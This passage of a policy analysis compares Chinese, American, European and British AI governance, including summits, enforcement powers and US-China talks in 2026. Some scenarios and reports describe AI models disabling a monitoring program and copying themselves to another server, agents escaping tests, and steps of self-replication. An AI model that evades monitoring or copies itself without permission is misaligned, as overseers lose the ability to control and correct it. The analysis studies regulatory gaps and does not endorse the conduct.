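|---|---|---|---|
| Filing before use | Required | Not for publishing the weights | Not required |
| Duty to report a failure | Yes, for illegal content | None specific to the model | Only if it becomes a serious cybersecurity incident |
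| Who can stop it | The company or the CAC | Each person who runs a copy | The company |
| Who pays for harm | The company, if at fault | Often the user or the firm offering the service | The company, if at fault and others suffer harm |

In the second case, the Hefei company has no Chinese customers. It puts the model's weights on an American website, and a firm in Brazil uses them to build a service that explains to teenagers how to make explosives. The 2023 measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so neither publishing the weights nor running the Brazilian service requires a filing. If a firm in Wuhan uses the same weights to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to file.

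The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has more power over foreign AI services used in China than over Chinese models released abroad. Article 20 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI lets it ask for technical steps against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking the service. It has no similar way to recall model weights once people abroad have downloaded them. The draft export controls wouldn't change much for ordinary open-weight releases, because approval would be automatic.

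China's Supreme People's Court wants judges to give open-source developers suitable relief from liability. Judges may excuse someone who offers code modules free of charge and publicly explains their functions and risks. The Chinese text, reproduced by Mondaq, refers to "some of the code modules" (部分代码模块) needed to develop AI software, so it is unclear whether a complete set of model weights counts. If it does, an honest warning could protect the company that published the weights from liability, though it would not protect people abroad from harm.

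In the third case, engineers training an unreleased model discover that it has switched off a monitoring program and copied itself to a server in another department. They delete the copy, find no leak, and carry on. Because there is no public service, the company does not have to file or to report illegal content. The incident-reporting rules probably don't apply either, since no outside network has been damaged. If the model had escaped and caused serious losses by breaking into a supplier's computers, the four-hour reporting deadline would have begun only then.

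One set of rules does cover laboratory research. Since December 2023, trial measures on the ethics of science and technology have required ethics committees to review certain research. Projects on a special list need a second review by outside experts. The list includes models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. A committee could ask the Hefei company how it would stop its model. But the company may run the committee itself, and the experts review a plan before the work starts, so the plan would not cover a model that turns out to be deceptive in its third month of training.

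The engineers could still report the fault to the CAC voluntarily. But nobody outside the company had noticed it, the product had broken no rule, and the CAC will later decide whether they may sell the product.

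## How the United States, the European Union and Britain compare

The table gives the main instrument on which each government relied in late 2026, whether it binds developers, and who checks that they comply.

| | China | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Not binding. Developers check themselves. | White House accord, September 2026. Not binding. Each company finds its own auditor. | AI Act. Binding, but its stop-button article applies only from December 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office check. | Tests by the AI Security Institute. Not binding. The Institute checks if the company lets it. |
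| Terrorist misuse | 2023 measures on generative AI. Binding on public services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) checks. | Criminal law. Binding on people who misuse AI. Police and prosecutors enforce it. | AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Binding. The AI Office checks. | Terrorism and weapons laws. Binding on people who misuse AI. Police and prosecutors enforce them. |
| Oversight system | Filing before launch. Binding on public services. The CAC checks. | State laws, above all California's. Binding. State officials check. | AI Act. Binding, with fines for model developers since August 2026. The AI Office checks. | No law for the most capable models. The Institute tests them by agreement. |

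### Human control

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a close counterpart to Zhang Jun's stop button. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system must be able to ignore or reverse its output and to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, as the shipping firm's employee did.

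But Article 14 would not help her, because booking cargo isn't on the list of "high-risk" uses. That list includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, and "high-risk" also covers products such as medical devices and lifts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. A private bank could therefore install loan software in November 2027 and run it for years without a stop button.

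The EU regulated the models themselves earlier. Since August 2025, companies offering models with "systemic risk" have had to test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in China's draft export controls. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

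US federal statements on human control mostly concern weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify how much is appropriate.

The main federal text on civilian AI is the accord that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

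The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the companies promise their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each company decides what it intends, so a laboratory that ordered its model to break into a competitor's servers would be committing a crime without breaking this promise. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories also have no common auditor or single method of testing, so one company's audit could be far easier than another's.

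The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, comes closer to the Chinese idea of a state that can intervene. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill applies to systems that a company already offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, a gap much like the one in China's rules.

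Britain has no general rule on human control of AI, but its government funds work to measure the danger. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That April, the Institute published a set of tests that break self-replication into steps, such as renting computing power, copying a model's parameters and keeping the copy running. The best model it tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do many of the steps but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Models have improved greatly since then. The method is still useful because it measures how well models can perform nearly the same steps that TC260 described in 2024 as a distant possibility.

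### Policies against terrorist misuse

American policy since 2025 has concentrated on dangerous abilities. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is mainly a plan for staying ahead of other countries, but it also calls for laboratories with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. A terrorist with a recipe from a chatbot would still need the material, so screening could catch him even if he had run an open-weight model on his own computer, where no developer could see his questions. However, a laboratory without federal funding could still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

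Trump signed an executive order addressing cyberattacks on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for early government access, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency runs the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

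The US arrangement covers models based only on their hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). It would not cover a model that was highly capable in virology but poor at hacking.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. They have to consider what a model could do for anyone who asks, so they don't need to know whether a particular user is a terrorist. This is easier for developers to apply than the Global AI Governance Initiative's clause on terrorists.

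Since June 2022, an EU regulation on terrorist content online has also required platforms to remove such content within one hour of an official order, unless it was published for education, journalism, art or research. The regulation covers material that users store with a company and share with the public, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's private answer about explosives until a user posts that answer on a forum to help attackers.

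The British AI Security Institute studies whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Since 2025, it has also had a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The team produces research and advice. To punish misuse, Britain relies on older laws written to deal with explosives and printed material.

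### How the definition changes what is forbidden

An activist might ask a chatbot to help him knock an oil company's computers offline for a week, to force the government to stop drilling. Nobody would be hurt.

Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, an activist could commit terrorism by trying to seriously disrupt an electronic system, if the aim is to influence the government and advance a political cause. A 2017 EU directive also covers attacks on computers, but only serious ones, such as those that hit many systems or critical infrastructure, with an aim such as unduly compelling a government to act. The main American definition of domestic terrorism requires an act dangerous to human life, so an activist whose attack put no lives at risk would probably be an ordinary criminal there. China's Counter-Terrorism Law defines terrorism to include harm to property for political ends, which looks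 wide enough to cover such an attack.

All four governments forbid the attack itself, so the chatbot should refuse everywhere. The difference would matter afterwards if the four had promised to share information about terrorists who misuse AI. Britain might then pass on the activist's name, while the United States might say that the promise didn't apply.

British law also restricts the possession of information more than American law does. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act, anyone who keeps a document likely to be useful to terrorists can go to prison for up to 15 years, even if they have no plan to attack anyone, unless they have a reasonable excuse. A student in Leeds who saved a chatbot's instructions for a bomb would need such an excuse, whereas prosecutors in Ohio would generally have to show that the student meant to commit a crime or help somebody else commit one.

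A leaflet calling for a peaceful referendum in Xinjiang would be legal in the United States, the European Union and Britain. American courts protect even advocacy of violence, unless the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. The EU directive on terrorism does not cover radical or controversial opinions on political questions.

Western governments can also apply the word "terrorist" loosely. In July 2025 Britain banned Palestine Action, a protest group whose members had damaged military aircraft, and police arrested hundreds of people who held up signs supporting it. The ban has since been challenged in court. While such a ban is in force, a chatbot that writes a poster praising the group may be helping its user commit an offence, which is close to the Chinese case. The British ban is still narrower, because a user could lawfully ask for a poster that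 makes the group's argument about arms sales without supporting the group. In the United States, Trump declared the loose anti-fascist movement known as antifa a domestic terrorist organisation in September 2025, although federal law has no procedure for doing so.

Governments also disagree about whether particular groups are terrorist. China blames the East Turkestan Islamic Movement for attacks in Xinjiang, and the UN Security Council and Britain list it as a terrorist group. The United States took it off one of its own lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. If Beijing asked an American AI company to close the accounts of the movement's supporters, the company could reasonably ask whom Beijing counts as a supporter and whether the movement still exists.

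### Who can enforce anything

The EU has the broadest legal powers over model developers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to examine general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But a company doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, whereas in China it would need the CAC's.

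So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. The AI Office, its unit for enforcing the Act on these models, sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If so, even companies that report incidents honestly can't tell her everything she wants to know.

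Staff numbers also limit EU oversight. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, several research groups and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). China's self-assessments have the same weakness, since they also rely on companies' own statements.

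In the United States, the binding rules for AI developers come from the states. California's law on frontier models, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has added safety audits, and California passed laws in October on how to approve the auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

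The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. When a Republican legislator in Utah proposed requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed". The bill died there, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. An executive order of December 2025 also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal moves against state laws is a statute.

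That could change in 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its first version would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and will control the agenda, but Trump can still veto a bill.

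American states and Chinese provinces are both trying out AI rules before their national legislatures act. China's local bills are mainly meant to promote the industry, while American ones are more often meant to restrain it. Industry lobbyists in the United States complain about the cost of following dozens of different laws. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one consistent standard. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposal to suspend state rules for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

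Outsiders couldn't judge the US federal arrangement for testing models before release because it was unpublished. In September 2026, a coalition of campaigners asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Chinese regulators publish most of their rules, though they say little about how they apply them.

Britain has no law for frontier AI. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that make the most powerful models, but by late 2026 its government had not introduced them. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' consent and cannot compel a company that does not want its models tested. Microsoft signed pre-release testing agreements with the Institute and its American counterpart on the same day, and the newsletter Superintelligence describes the British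 agreement as the broader of the two.

### A model that can help make a pathogen

A large developer with $10 billion in turnover is testing a new model a month before release. Testers find that the model can guide a biology student through making a known virus more contagious. The company has signed the European code and the White House accord, and it wants to release the model on schedule.

In China, the company would have to file the model with the CAC before offering it to the public, and the CAC could refuse. But the 31 risks in the national standard don't include biological weapons, so the company could write a complete and honest safety report without mentioning the virus.

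In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computing threshold, and it must assess the biological danger. By signing the code, it has promised to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, which the company is the first to judge. It has also promised to send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release.

The AI Office would probably do little during that month. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules while a company was still testing a model, unless the model escaped and affected the EU market. This seems to conflict with Stan's account that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The official's statement is the better guide to what the Commission will do first, though a court might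 read the Act differently.

After release, the Commission could restrict the model and fine the company up to $300 million. If the company had published the weights, a restriction would come late, because the student could already have a copy.

The US federal government might never hear about the virus. The June order covers models that are good at hacking. Under the accord, the company should monitor biological dangers, and its auditor and board committee should learn of any problem, but the signatories did not promise to tell the government. A federal testing centre might find the danger if the company has agreed to let it test the model.

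California comes closest to requiring disclosure. The company must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases the model. The law allows the release unless the company has promised in its own safety framework to hold back any model with this ability. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.01 per cent of the company's turnover.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests for this kind of ability and might have found it before the company did. The institute could warn ministers and advise the company to wait, but ministers have no AI law under which to stop the release. Like the other three, Britain can prosecute anyone who develops the virus as a weapon.

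No published rule in any of the four systems clearly requires the company to report the discovery immediately. The CAC has the strongest power to keep the model off the market, but its standard tests aren't designed to find the danger. European regulators ask about the danger but can act mainly after the launch. Adding a question about pathogens to the Chinese standard would be easier than giving the British or American government the power to refuse a launch, because a committee can revise the standard, while the new power would need a law.

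### The dispute over pace

None of these rules limits how fast companies can develop models. In September 2026, some leaders of the American laboratories argued that the lack of such a limit was the problem.

On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that progress "should be slower", and Elon Musk also supported moderation.

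Amodei wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world, and asked the United States to keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thought American companies could safely slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

Chinese state media responded to the second message. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. China Daily described the three executives' calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Channel NewsAsia reports that China Daily also compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guests.

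This complaint has some merit. An American who asks China to slow down while asking his own government to keep China behind is asking for two concessions and offering little in return. The editorials are weaker as a reply to Amodei's warning, because they don't show that he is wrong about the agents, and he could be right about the danger even if he is self-interested. A friendly answer was also less likely because, days earlier, three American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models.

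Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. He was much milder the next day, when he answered questions about the wider warnings from AI experts. He called for governments to strengthen safeguards promptly to stop AI from getting out of control, and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat.

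The two statements can be reconciled, though either one alone gives a poor idea of China's position. On the first day Guo rejected an American proposal to contain China, and on the second he accepted that the technology is dangerous. He didn't endorse a slowdown on either day.

Trump also refused to slow AI development. On 13 September he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he compared the warnings about AI to a "global warming scam", wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart president", and claimed that restrictions would help China.

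Trump and Global Times rejected the same idea for opposite reasons because they were picturing different slowdowns. Trump thought that American companies would slow down alone, which would let China catch up. The newspaper thought that both countries would slow down while the United States kept its chip controls, which would keep China behind by roughly the same gap.

Writing in ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, raises a practical difficulty with Amodei's plan. People in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead of China before slowing down, but when she asked how far ahead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. She argues that this makes "get ahead first" a permanent reason to put off regulation. She also thinks Americans overrate many of China's advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity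 as the United States, but it can't use the surplus for AI without the advanced chips it lacks.

Qian's argument is persuasive about the missing number but less so about the threat. An American official could accept everything she writes about chips and still worry that a long pause would give China time to make better ones.

The accord that Trump signed two weeks later includes promises about monitoring and audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. The laboratories may also find it legally risky to slow down together without government approval. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing the laboratories of coordinating to "pace" development.

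### Differences of wording and differences of policy

The World Internet Conference reports that Sam Daws, an adviser to an Oxford University programme on AI governance, sees a "high degree of similarity" between European, American and Chinese laws on testing, safe deployment and monitoring. The laws do cover similar subjects, but the pathogen case shows how limited that similarity is, because the three systems test for different things and give different people the power to act on the results.

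Some apparent disagreements are only about words. Xi asks that AI remain under human control, and American companies promise that their technology "behaves as intended", but both want a machine that does what somebody wants. The British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" marked a real change of emphasis in English, but *anquan* would be a normal Chinese translation of both words. Since 29 September, an executive order has required American officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever they can. An official American letter about super intelligence may therefore concern a tax chatbot, whereas the CAC-linked report of September used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a translator who didn't know about the order could cause alarm in Beijing.

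Other differences are in policy. According to OhmyNews, TC260's framework covers risks that American documents do not, such as threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", information cocoons (feeds that show people only what they already like), damage to cultural diversity, and strain on China's climate goals.

The contrast is real, but OhmyNews overstates it. American officials also worry about what chatbots say, and in July 2025 Trump signed an order to keep the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases". If officials object to a chatbot's output, an American company may lose a federal contract but can still sell the chatbot to everybody else, while a Chinese company can lose the whole public market. Europeans share some of China's other concerns. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, and harmful manipulation,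 a risk listed in the code, overlaps with cognitive warfare.

Export controls divide China and the United States more deeply. TC260 counts foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI. Many American officials regard the same controls as a safety measure because they keep the most powerful AI from a rival. Europeans also worry about depending on foreign technology, and Virkkunen's portfolio is called technological sovereignty, but they treat this dependence as an industrial and security issue rather than a flaw in AI.

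Agreeing on definitions wouldn't resolve this. If American and Chinese officials met to reduce the risks on both their lists, the Chinese side could ask for the chips as a safety measure, and the American side could refuse, also on safety grounds. China was already complaining in January 2025, when Guo accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and misusing export controls to suppress China, according to People's Daily's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on AI, also citing national security, which has made it harder for Beijing to object to such controls in principle.

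## Joint declarations, talks and rival international bodies

China and the United States regulate AI very differently, but they have endorsed several of the same documents. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, backed each other's United Nations resolutions in 2024 and joined a summit declaration in New Delhi in 2026. None of these texts creates a legal duty. China did not sign the most specific of the summit texts, which came from Seoul.

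### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government lists 28 countries and the European Union as having backed the summit's declaration, although MIRI counts thirty countries. The declaration's backers warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether people misused the models or lost control of them. They promised to keep studying the dangers and to meet again.

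The next day a smaller group, including the United States and the EU, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help to test new models before release. China had helped to describe the danger, but it was not part of this agreement, partly because the British hosts had reserved some sessions for like-minded countries.

Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 were more precise, naming models that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. TC260's framework still has no such thresholds. China attended but did not sign. One Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.AI), went further than its government by joining a set of voluntary company commitments. Under these, the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it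 could not keep the model's severe risks below limits the company had set itself.

More governments took part in the later summits, but they were asked to do less. The table also lists the two resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in 2024.

| Text | Backers | China | United States | On human control | On malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Warns of "unintended issues of control" | Warns of intentional misuse, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
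| UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | More than 120 co-sponsors | Co-sponsor | Author | Human oversight, such as the review of automated decisions | Warns of malicious design and use |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Models that deceive people or copy themselves | Chemical and biological weapons |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity, July 2024 | More than 140 co-sponsors | Author | Co-sponsor | Little; mainly about access to AI | Little |
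| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | Yes | No | Nothing on losing control | Nothing on terrorists |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes | A general wish for secure and trustworthy AI | The same general wish |

Britain also refused to sign in Paris, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security.

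Both UN resolutions leave out military AI. The closest thing to a prohibition in the American resolution is a call for governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and each government decides for itself which systems those are. The Chinese resolution covers training, infrastructure and access for poorer countries, and includes a call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats can quote that phrase against American limits on chip exports, although the United States co-sponsored the text.

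None of the six texts requires a laboratory to tell its government that a new model has copied itself to another server, or requires the government to tell anyone else. This is true even in a country that signed all six, whose government would have warned about that danger in Seoul and promised cooperation in Bletchley.

### China's action plan and the Shanghai organisation

China put forward its own programme at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has 13 points, most of them about spreading AI: data centres, clean power, open-source communities, training courses and the use of AI in farming and health care.

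Point 10, on safety, calls for timely risk assessment, management by category and level of risk, a system for testing AI, and the sharing of information about threats. It also proposes ways to trace how people use AI services, to prevent misuse. TC260 was already recommending most of these measures within China. The plan calls for "controllability" but, unlike the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, does not use the phrase "human control" or mention terrorists. Xi used the phrase repeatedly in 2026, so its omission here hardly marks a change in policy. The plan was written for developing countries, which mostly want access to the technology.

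The most practical idea is point 12's suggestion of "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". If Kenya recognised a Chinese assessment, a company from Hangzhou could sell its medical chatbot in Nairobi without a second round of tests. That would save money and help a regulator with few engineers. But Kenya would also take on the weaknesses of the Chinese tests, and could accept a certified model that nobody had tested with questions about pathogens.

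Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body at the same conference, and governments signed the agreement establishing it, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports 29 signatories, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 12 Asian countries and 10 African countries. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) names Pakistan and Kazakhstan as signatories, but does not make clear whether China is one of the 29 or an additional signatory. Neither report names the United States, Britain or any EU member as a signatory.

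China says the organisation's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance. Neither report mentions a power to inspect laboratories, set binding standards or punish members. Xi was more specific about what China would give developing countries. Besides the training places, he promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, according to Ng and Chan. A government that joins to get these warnings has not necessarily adopted China's views on how to oversee AI.

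George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that the organisation could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. The United States launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to secure AI supply chains among its partners, including Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel, the Philippines and India. The comparison helps show the rivalry, but the two groups have different purposes. Pax Silica concerns who makes chips and supplies minerals, and a country could in principle belong to both.

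### Why China prefers the United Nations

China says the UN should be the main forum for governing AI, and the action plan supports two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. It publishes a yearly summary of the evidence and may not prescribe policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all member states together once a year to compare their approaches. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can test a model or order a company to do anything.

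| Body | Who belongs | What it does | Position of the rival power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in their own right | Summarises evidence every year | The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, although two of the experts are American |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discusses policy every year | The United States rejects global governance of AI by international bodies |
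| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Promotes cooperation and training | No report of the United States joining |
| Pax Silica | The United States and partners | Coordinates supply chains | China is outside it |

The official argument for the UN is that AI affects everybody, so everybody should help write the rules. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun linked the UN's central role to a "just and reasonable" system on 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. The argument has substance, because a farmer in Malawi may lose his savings to an AI fraud designed abroad, and his government had no seat at the Bletchley or Seoul summits.

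China also has its own interest in choosing the UN. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, where each country has one, and China has close ties with many of them. The G7, a group of rich democracies, wrote its own principles for AI developers in 2023 without China. UN texts also tend to respect sovereignty, so they are unlikely to criticise censorship. And because the General Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters, China can support a strong role for the UN without accepting inspections.

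The Shanghai organisation fits awkwardly with China's preference for the UN as the main channel. Poor countries might ask why they need a second body, headquartered in China. Chinese officials can answer that the new organisation trains people and builds infrastructure while the UN debates rules, but that answer would no longer work if the organisation started issuing its own rules.

China and European governments also find common ground on the UN's role. In November 2026 the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers, Wang Yi and Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, citing the South China Morning Post. It also called for continued dialogue about export controls. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that China needs to produce advanced chips, so Beijing also had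 a trade reason to want the statement.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Xi and Biden had agreed the previous November. Diplomats and White House staff led the two delegations, which issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, although he and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in autumn 2024.

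The talks resumed under Trump, who agreed to a dialogue when he visited Beijing in May 2026. By September, different officials were leading them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations. Taiwan's United Daily News adds that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials meeting in New York before the leaders' summit discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats.

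This gives the talks more authority than they had in Geneva, because He Lifeng can call on ministries that a foreign ministry official would have to persuade. The arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs, farm goods and chips. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, the officials responsible for discussing runaway agents would also be handling the trade dispute.

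Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two agreements but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to CBS News, the White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use that term, but Chinese announcements kept the usual word for AI.

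The two names probably refer to the same meetings, so the difference is harmless for now. It could cause problems when officials have to define which incidents the channel covers, because the American term now applies to any AI, including ordinary systems.

### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. They did not publish a joint text on AI, so what they agreed has to be pieced together from three accounts.

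Global Times reported that Xi asked for the two sides to communicate and coordinate more against AI safety risks. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", remarking that the technology "may be too super". The language was new for Trump, who in September had called for leaving AI alone. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them.

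The third account, from Bessent, concerns military decisions. In a single interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the understanding in two ways. In one version, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck by itself would violate the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as major, how much human involvement is enough, and how to check compliance.

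Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions stay with people. He also thinks experts have not worked out enough concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Officials could begin developing these scenarios without settling any trade dispute.

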